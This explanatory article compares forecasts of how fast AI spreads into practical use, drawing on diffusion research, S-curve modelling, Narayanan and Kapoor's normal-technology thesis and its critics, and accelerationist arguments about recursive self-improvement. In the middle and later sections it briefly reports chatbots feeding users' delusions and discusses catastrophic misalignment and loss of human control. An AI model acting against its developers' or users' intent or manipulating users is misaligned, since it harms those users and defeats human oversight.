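# How fast AI reaches practical use: realistic, hype-driven and doom-driven forecasts compared

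## What does it take for a new technology to reach practical use?

Technology diffusion is the process by which an invention spreads through an economy and changes how people work. Economists and sociologists have traced it for seed corn, steamships, telephones and the internet, and people now use their terms to argue about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems have improved quickly on tests of programming, mathematics and science, but forecasters disagree by decades about how soon those gains will reach hospitals, law offices and building sites. Techno-realists expect AI to transform the economy, but only as fast as products, organisations and institutions change. Accelerationists expect the change to be fast and mostly good, and they want fewer obstacles to it. Catastrophists also expect rapid progress, but think it carries a substantial risk of disaster, including humans losing control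 of AI systems.

These camps disagree about the present as well as the future. Some consider a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users the fastest adoption in history, while others think the technology has barely started to spread. Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several events that can happen years apart.

### From invention to adaptation

The older scheme has three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) traces it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied it to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their usage, invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to generate more text. Innovation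 is building products that use those methods. Diffusion is the social process by which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require new norms, new laws and changes in how firms are organised.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), splits development into capabilities and products, and diffusion into early adoption by individuals and structural adaptation, which usually requires many people to act together. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed a software example for each of the four stages, a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it.

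| Stage | Example from software | Usual measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same approaches |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of professionals with and without the tool | Unreliability; the last stretch of product work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
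| Structural adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person | Economic indicators | Reorganisation; laws and norms |

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, have to pass through all four stages. At the first, developers have only a model that can produce working code in a test. One of the two measures that dominate discussion of this stage is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. It measures capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but Narayanan notes that lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions.

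An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the best horizon of 2025 at about two and a half hours for 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes for 80%. According to the report, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Such figures date quickly, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since measured longer horizons for later models.

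To turn such a model into a product, a company has to give it access to a programmer's files, let it run tests, limit what it may delete and make its changes easy to inspect. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent's code worked, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Programmers then have to learn which jobs they can safely hand over and how closely to check the results. This stage, early adoption, can take one person only weeks. A software firm that wants to reorganise around agents needs longer, because it must decide who reviews code that no employee wrote, how many beginners to hire, and who answers to the customer when the program fails.

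Later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because developers improve a product by watching people use it. The speed of this loop varies widely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and passed the best humans within hours. Driverless cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

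### Deployment, adoption and depth of use

Deployment means making a capability available to users. Adoption means that a person or organisation uses it. Depth of use covers how often they use it, for how many tasks, and how much of their work depends on it. Software companies can deploy to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and they routinely do so with AI, but adoption and depth of use can lag far behind.

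OpenAI added "thinking" models to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that work through a problem step by step before answering. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that people change their habits slowly. But they also report that use of the thinking models jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which had a switch that chose the model automatically. Some of the slow adoption was therefore due to a menu that most people never opened, a problem the product team could fix in one release.

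Surveys of the whole population show a similar gap. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Averaged over the workforce, this is 12 to 84 minutes in a forty-hour week. The survey compared generative AI with the personal computer, which had reached 20% of adults three years after its first mass-market release, while generative AI had reached 40% after two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that someone who bought a PC spent a lot of money and probably used it for hours, whereas trying a chatbot is free. They argue that the PC may have spread faster on some measures. Their objection doesn't show that it did, but it does show that counting users isn't enough to settle the question.

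A high-risk profession can adopt AI quickly by using it for lower-risk tasks. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but many were using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

### The S-curve, and why its early part misleads

The share of people who have adopted a technology, plotted against time, usually forms a stretched S. A few enthusiasts start, growth steepens as others follow, and it levels off when few potential users remain. Economists offer two main explanations. One is that adopters differ, so that a large firm with skilled staff gains from a new machine years before a small one does. The other is that adoption spreads like an epidemic, with each user's experience reducing the uncertainty of the next. The sociologist Everett Rogers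 leaned towards the second. In his standard textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), he placed the take-off at about 10 to 20% adoption, when people begin hearing about the technology from others like themselves.

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Y(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, L is the ceiling on that share, k is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption stands at half of L and grows fastest.

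A forecaster usually wants to know L, and early data say almost nothing about it. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to roughly L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt). This is plain exponential growth, and the ceiling appears in it only when multiplied by a term that depends on the midpoint. A low ceiling with an early midpoint therefore produces nearly the same numbers as a high ceiling with a late one. Suppose an invented technology roughly doubles its users every year at first (k ≈ 0.69), and consider three possible futures for it:

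| Year | Ceiling 20%, midpoint year 5 | Ceiling 40%, midpoint year 6 | Ceiling 80%, midpoint year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 10 | 19% | 38% | 71% |

In year 3, these futures are too similar to distinguish with a survey that has a margin of error of one or two percentage points. By year 10, the technology is a niche product in one of them and close to universal in another.

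Forecasting becomes easier near the midpoint of the adoption curve. If the curve is symmetric, like the logistic, its ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint, and *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows that data up to the midpoint are enough to estimate the rest well. But the forecaster has to know that the curve is symmetric, and it may not be. By the midpoint, half of the eventual adopters have also already adopted.

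Curve-fitting software can also bias forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study of 35,000 S-curves fitted to simulated, noisy data. The fitted curves tended to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allowed, especially when the data were noisier. The recommendation is to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. A plateau in AI use predicted from a few years of survey data may therefore be a product of the fitting method. But even the preferred fit has a ceiling, so this bias doesn't justify extending the steep part of the curve upward without limit.

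The formula also describes only the number of adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), found that technologies stop following a logistic path once the measure includes how intensively people use them. AI is harder still to model because it keeps changing while it spreads. To account for this, Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, calculates the real extent of automation by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could technically perform by the share of those that firms actually hand over, which follows a logistic curve. Assuming that AI could perform 60% of tasks in the long run and that firms automate 80% of those, 48% of all tasks would be automated. Although both percentages are assumptions, the method is useful because it allows for better models raising the limit on automation even while firms are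 slow to approach it.

### How long earlier technologies took

Rogers opened his book with cases where an obvious improvement failed to spread. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships bound for India. They stayed healthy, but 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point. The naval physician James Lind tested citrus fruit again in 1747 and cured his patients in days. The British Navy adopted citrus in 1795, and the merchant fleet did so in 1865. Other remedies had their own supporters, and Lind was not prominent in naval medicine. The Navy readily adopted new ships and guns, so general conservatism does not explain the delay.

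Rogers traced most differences in speed to five attributes, all of them as the potential user perceives them:

- relative advantage over whatever the innovation replaces
- compatibility with existing values, habits and needs
- complexity, which slows adoption
- trialability, or how easily someone can test it on a small scale
- observability, or how visible the results are to others

Mobile phones became common in the United States within a few years, while seat belts took decades. Trialability, or how easily people can try a technology before committing to it, was important for hybrid seed corn. Every Iowa farmer in a 1943 study had first planted it on part of their land, and the typical farmer took many years to expand from that trial to the whole acreage. Anyone can try a chatbot in a minute, but a hospital that wants software to decide which patients to admit has no such easy way to test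 it.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the standard source on delays across whole countries, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, and infer it from the shape of the country's later growth in use. The average lag was 45 years. An earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the lags varied widely. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years.

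Adoption lags have shortened steadily. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, as the two economists acknowledge. At that rate, a lag of 15 years would fall to zero for technologies invented 35 years later.

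Fink and colleagues, at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, PCs 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks 2. The most recent figures call for caution, partly because the mobile data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The data also end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 can only show a short lag, because countries that adopt it later are not yet counted. Some newer technologies were still slow to arrive, with solar power taking 56 years and electric cars 37. New technologies do tend to arrive faster than older ones did, but the trend is strongest where they can run on existing infrastructure.

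A short lag also doesn't mean that a country uses a technology intensively. Across all 31 technologies, developing economies used the ones they had adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies did.

### Choosing a precedent

Lags range from 2 years to more than a century, so a forecast depends heavily on which technology AI is compared with. People who expect slow change tend to choose electricity, the textbook example of a general-purpose technology, which is one that is used across most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Such technologies need a great deal built around them. The car needed roads, filling stations and repair shops, and Fink and colleagues observe that new ways of organising a business have often mattered as much as the original machine. This is why factories took decades to gain much from electric motors.

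The opposite choice is to compare AI with smartphone apps. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects that social networks are of little use until one's friends join, that Spotify began by invitation only, and that Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. Over the next year, ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million users to 200 million. But a forecaster who had fitted an S-curve to that slowdown would have been badly wrong, because by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week.

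The internet falls somewhere between electricity and the app, and it is especially relevant because AI reaches users over the networks and devices that spread with it. The app is a fair precedent for how soon people can try a new model. Electricity is a better guide to how soon an insurer or a ministry will rebuild its procedures around one, unless AI can do part of that rebuilding itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Accelerationists and catastrophists think capable AI will speed it up much more.

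### Different speeds in different sectors

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that AI reaches practical use at different speeds. It reports that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Experts in a forecasting survey expected driverless vehicles to remain limited in 2030, and named cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulators among the reasons. Small and medium-sized enterprises employ about 60% of the world's workers, and many lack the technical staff, computing infrastructure or money to integrate AI.

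Experts disagree about whether these gaps will close quickly. Some point to the sectors where AI has already spread fast and expect others to follow once organisations see real productivity gains and competitors pulling ahead. Others think organisations and regulators inherently take years to adapt, whatever the technology can do. The spread of coding assistants doesn't settle the question, because programmers could adopt them one at a time without a regulator's approval. A sector such as medicine, where adoption needs outside approval, would be a better test. If the three to five years that adoption takes there shrank as the systems improved, that would support the first view. If the delay held steady through several generations of much better models, that would support the second.

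## What do techno-realists claim about the pace of AI?

Techno-realists expect the delay in medicine to continue even as the models improve. They argue that most of it comes from the hospital, the regulator and the patient's body, none of which a better model changes. Their position began in the 1990s as a complaint about how people talked about the internet.

### Before AI

In March 1998 twelve writers and editors, including Andrew Shapiro, David Shenk and Steven Johnson, signed a statement of what they called technorealism. Another signatory circulated *Technorealism* on a mailing list (Bennahum, 1998). The group wanted a middle ground between techno-utopians and neo-Luddites, who distrust new technology on principle. They saw the internet as one more in a long series of technologies that included the car, the telephone and television, all of which had brought large benefits and large costs.

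Most of their eight principles concern policy, such as copyright and the government's authority online. One comes close to a claim about pace. It says that wiring the schools won't save them, because unequal funding, oversized classes and crumbling buildings have almost nothing to do with technology. The signatories were responding to promises by President Clinton and others that computers would revolutionise education. The later arguments about AI rest on the same idea, that a tool can't remove obstacles unrelated to it, but the 1998 group gave no time scale.

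Agar and Whatley (2024) revived the name in *The Techno-Realist Manifesto*, which attacks overconfident forecasters. Nicholas Agar is a philosopher and Stuart Whatley an editor, and their title is a response to "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen. They describe a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever experts can imagine doing with technology is almost within reach. One cause is selective memory. People remember the moon landing and the end of smallpox, but rarely the inventions that failed to solve the problems they were meant to solve. Ignorance also makes a goal look nearer, because someone who doesn't know the later steps towards a cancer cure can't see the obstacles in them. Agar and Whatley worry that this bias leads to bad decisions now. For example, a government that counts on future machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air has less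 reason to cut emissions.

The horizon bias explains why many forecasts are too early, but it doesn't prove that any particular forecast is. Agar and Whatley grant that a lone genius could find a cure for cancer tomorrow, but they compare planning on it to bidding on a mansion because you have bought a lottery ticket. They don't explain what takes up the time in AI development, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate how long it will take.

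### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor do. Their own phrase is "normal technology" rather than techno-realism, but their essay of April 2025 is the fullest version of the position for AI. Its argument about pace has four steps:

1. AI has its effects when people use it, not when researchers invent it.
2. Each stage between invention and widespread use has its own speed limit.
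3. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system.
4. Large economic and social effects will therefore take decades, even if capabilities keep rising.

The first step in the argument is that a model can't raise a firm's output or injure a patient until someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the strong conclusion that the speed of AI research isn't directly relevant to the speed of AI's impact.

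Narayanan and Kapoor then look for a speed limit at each of the four stages, from capabilities to structural adaptation. For research, they cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years. This limit on research is the least convincing of the limits, because a field can make rapid progress by improving one established idea. But they say their argument would hold even if research could speed up without limit.

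Product development is slow for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe computing as a ladder in which each new rung, such as machine learning or the large language model, reduces the programming that a new task requires. Translation software now needs almost none, but the systems that choose what people see on social media run on general-purpose models and still need something like a million lines of other code. Much of what an organisation knows is also not written down. Developers therefore have to repeat the cycle of trial and error in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

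Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped to compile about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool from the health-software company Epic, meant to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), shows the reason for caution. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been picking up cases that doctors had already detected.

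The claim that the limits lie outside the system matters most, because a sceptical reader could reply that better AI would avoid such blunders and write the million lines of code as well. Without this claim, the rest of the argument would also fit a technology that passed through all four stages in five years. A drug trial may require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and a laboratory can't replace it with computation. Learning which economic policies work can mean experimenting on people, and societies restrict how fast anyone may do so.

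Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect gradual change. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Because the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing, they don't expect AI to suddenly become able to do all of them.

The forecast is partly a recommendation. In their September 2025 clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. A government could remove such a limit by waiving drug trials, or a company could do so by letting AI agents act without supervision. In *Lab vs. Life* (2025), Steve Newman reduces the thesis to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and the choice is that people will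 resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. Better AI would strengthen that temptation, so if the prediction is wrong, people could also give in.

### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to matter about as much, though "normal" has often been misread as "trivial". They describe their expectations for AI's effect on labour as towards the aggressive end of what economists predict.

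Techno-realists think a technology's social effects are harder to foresee than its technical progress. AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions took most observers by surprise. The techno-realists' best example is a 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

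The thesis also doesn't mean that progress will stall. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor told new sympathisers that they had probably misunderstood it. The thesis predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

Techno-realists make an argument about diffusion, meaning how quickly AI comes into practical use, which separates them from sceptics who think capabilities will soon stop improving. When a new model does something that was supposed to be impossible, those sceptics have to revise their position, while a techno-realist can accept the result and ask who will use the model, for what, and with whose permission. The distinction is easy to miss because the same people sometimes make both arguments. Narayanan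 and Kapoor's "AI scaling myths" (2024) predicted that the gains from making models larger would run out, and in August 2026 they reported that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. If either judgment turned out to be wrong, it would weaken their record in forecasting capabilities, but the argument about diffusion would still stand.

Capability still matters to the thesis, because barriers outside an AI system are seriously tested only when the system is good enough to run into them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reaching the capability thresholds for real-world impact would stress their claims "much more acutely". The better the models of 2026 and after, the more we can learn about these barriers from any remaining delay.

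### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan restated the thesis in July 2026, in a keynote in Seoul at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main research meetings. The published version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), says that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The 2026 version includes this exception in its main claim. The 2025 clarification had already said in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement, but its main text had presented the thesis as holding even then.

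Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would by itself cause the break. He says people in the industry treat four things as if they came together: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. He compares them to a group of islands. Explorers can use one name for all of them from far away, but as they get closer they need to know which island they are heading for. Even "self-improvement" could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world.

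In the keynote, Narayanan concedes to the optimists that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in one sense, already here. He thinks existing models could transform the economy even if they never improved, once people had spent a couple of decades removing the barriers to their use. For the same reason, he doesn't think a country would collect the rewards simply by being first to build a certain model. In his view, structural adaptation, the slowest stage, had hardly started by mid-2026, even in software engineering.

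### Resilience instead of restriction

If the danger comes from how AI is used, the main defences should focus on use too. Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to build resilience. Following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, they define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Their proposals include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and giving defenders AI tools that find security flaws before attackers do. They also want developers to be more transparent.

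They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also mean that a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it. They acknowledge that some of their own proposals carry the opposite risk. For example, releasing models for anyone to use promotes competition but would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

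They also see slow diffusion as a drawback because it delays the benefits. They want governments to remove some barriers, and point out that regulation can speed adoption as well as slow it. For example, a US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online business.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering a critic who accepted that AI looked like a normal technology in the economic data, but thought its usefulness for cyberattacks and biological weapons justified restricting what companies may release. They set out the drawbacks of such restrictions and asked why governments had been so reluctant to invest in resilience. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had the technorealists on its programme in March 1998 and now has both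 men as affiliates, highlighted their conclusion that improving ordinary policymaking is hard but necessary.

The critic has found a real gap in the case for resilience. Regulators, insurers and lawyers slow a hospital's adoption of AI, which protects the public from a rash purchase. A criminal faces none of these constraints and can adopt a new model the day it comes out. The case for resilience therefore can't rely on everyone else adopting AI slowly, and it is weaker if governments won't pay for the defences.

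Narayanan and Kapoor also classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. He also compares their reasoning to that of people who, in early March 2020, dismissed a pandemic as unlikely because it required assumptions that nobody had yet confirmed.

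Alexander is right that being unsure whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite treat it that way in practice. They sort their resilience measures into four groups and expect three of the groups to help whatever AI turns out to be. The AI Futures Project endorses many of the same measures and describes the two men as about 75% allies.

### Whose adoption sets the pace?

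On speed, Alexander mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open a chatbot. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without any decision by their institutions.

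In their 2025 clarification, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to respond point by point, but on adoption they replied that professionals mostly use AI for lower-risk tasks. The American Medical Association's figure for doctors who ask a chatbot for a second opinion is far below the other survey's 76%. The two surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors, and neither measured how much of a decision the doctors handed over. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument here, because an individual can bypass an institution to ask AI for advice but can't reorganise the institution that way, and reorganisation is the part they expect to take decades.

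But Alexander also makes a narrower argument that Narayanan and Kapoor don't rebut. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mostly on rapid adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated, expert in the technology and eager to use it in their own research. A laboratory that uses its own model to build the next one is already a user, so the distinction between inventing AI and using it gives little reason to expect a delay there. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude the military from their analysis. About the companies, they reply that AI self-improvement can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world, which may be true but is the claim in dispute. They make a good case that the average firm will change slowly, but a much weaker one that every important actor will.

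Alexander also disputes the lesson they draw from the slow progress of driverless cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months. If the cars needed so much longer because AI learns less from each example, then the delay came from the AI itself, and a better learner could shorten it. This objection is partly right. But teenagers start with years of experience of seeing and moving, and society already knows roughly how dangerous they are. A company with a new kind of driver has to prove that the driver is safe, which takes many miles however quickly the system learned. Similarly, faster learning wouldn't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

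### Is AI too different from electricity?

Other critics think the comparison with earlier technologies is wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, makes this case most directly, arguing that earlier general-purpose technologies gave human minds better tools, while AI imitates the mind itself. Slow diffusion doesn't show that AI is normal, the essay argues, because a transformation can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. And if failed predictions of a radical break were enough to dismiss the next one, nobody could ever predict a change larger than those already seen. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) adds that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

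Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in advance. They wrote in their 2025 clarification that they were proposing to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies unless specific evidence points the other way, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. That answers the objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't show that electricity is the right precedent for a technology that might do part of the reorganising itself. On pace, however, the critic concedes more than the essay's title suggests, granting that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

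The two sides disagree more sharply over whether AI can far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most real-world tasks it can't. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. Alexander replies that the limit of human performance has kept rising. In 1980 an observer would have taken professional pundits as the limit, but researchers have since identified far better forecasters and better ways of combining their judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the limit rises with data, training and tools, but they count AI among those tools, so people who use AI improve as it does.

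*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes the claim true by definition, since every gain by the machine also counts as a gain for the human. In chess, for example, former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers from 1998, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example and explain it by the computer's speed. The essay counters with protein shape prediction, where people weren't held back by speed, but accuracy had stuck at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

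The critic is right, because the useful comparison is between AI working alone and AI working with a person, and no definition of human intelligence can guarantee that the person will add anything. But this weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety, which rely on people staying in control, more than it weakens their forecast of economic change. They point out that a reader can accept one set of arguments without the other. Even if an AI predicted drug effects better than any scientist, the drugs would still have to go through trials, unless regulators came to trust the predictions instead.

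### Could anything prove the thesis wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They welcome this, and say that anyone who accepts that capabilities affect society only through a long chain of products, users and institutions already subscribes to the thesis. That causal picture is hard to deny, but someone could accept it and still expect AI to pass through the whole chain by 2032. The camps disagree about whether the process takes decades, and saying that it does is a strong claim, not a tautology. Because Narayanan and Kapoor leave this claim out when they define their thesis as the causal picture alone, the thesis becomes easier to agree with but harder to test.

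Techno-realists have also been reluctant to name dates. The AI Futures Project couldn't get them to give a probability of transformative AI by any given year, so it guessed 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. When asked to describe 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They refused to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because, they said, doing so makes sense only to people who believe technology determines the future. They think political choices could still lead to very different worlds.

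This is a good reason not to write a detailed story about 2035, but it doesn't justify avoiding probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor already make a probabilistic claim when they call their account the "median outcome", which implies that faster and slower outcomes are about equally likely. Anyone who can place the median at "decades" should be able to estimate how likely the same change is within ten years, even if the estimate is a wide range.

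Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis can be tested, despite the charge that nothing could count against it. They make testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion. They also expect slow adoption to remain the norm wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and they call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to watch. If hospitals, courts or banks handed over major decisions to AI within two or three years of its becoming capable of them, that would be strong evidence against their thesis. The weak point is their exception for a "discontinuity". Unless they say beforehand what would qualify, they could attribute any sudden change to a discontinuity and still maintain that adoption is normally slow.

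A stable economy is weaker evidence for the techno-realists than it seems. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. He thought this fit well with the idea that AI is a normal technology. But in 2025 the AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement to begin two to ten years later, so ordinary growth in early 2026 fits its forecast too.

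## Why do accelerationists and catastrophists expect faster change?

Most forecasters of fast change expect recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan treats as an exception. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People who expect one soon think, as Alexander does, that the pace of change depends more on a few AI companies than on hospitals and insurers.

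Accelerationists and catastrophists disagree about whether to welcome faster change. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-established organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. Both Andreessen and MIRI treat AI as transformative. Andreessen expects abundance and does not want regulators to interfere. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity, and wants governments to halt or strictly control its development.

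### The case for acceleration

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He describes a loop in which technology lowers prices, lower prices leave people with more to spend, and their spending pays for more technology. He expects AI to strengthen this loop and thinks an "intelligence takeoff" is near, but gives no date. His case for speed is mainly moral. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so slowing it down would let people die, and he calls those deaths a form of murder.

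This explains why delay might be harmful, but it doesn't show that the delay will be short. One of Andreessen's own examples suggests otherwise. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but the country didn't build them. Andreessen says it could do so whenever it chooses. A techno-realist could agree, but add that the country hasn't chosen to in the fifty years since.

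Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that artificial general intelligence by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He extends two trends. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding the equivalent of another threefold increase, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. He also counts gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent. By his comparison, these trends had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in four years, and he bases the 2027 date on a second jump of that size.

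He answers people who doubt that AI can soon do every job by arguing that it only has to do AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay's second chapter, he describes that job as reading papers, having ideas, coding experiments and interpreting the results, all of which happen on a computer. He estimates that a leading company could soon run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. If they compressed ten years of algorithmic progress into one, algorithms would become about 100,000 times more efficient in that year.

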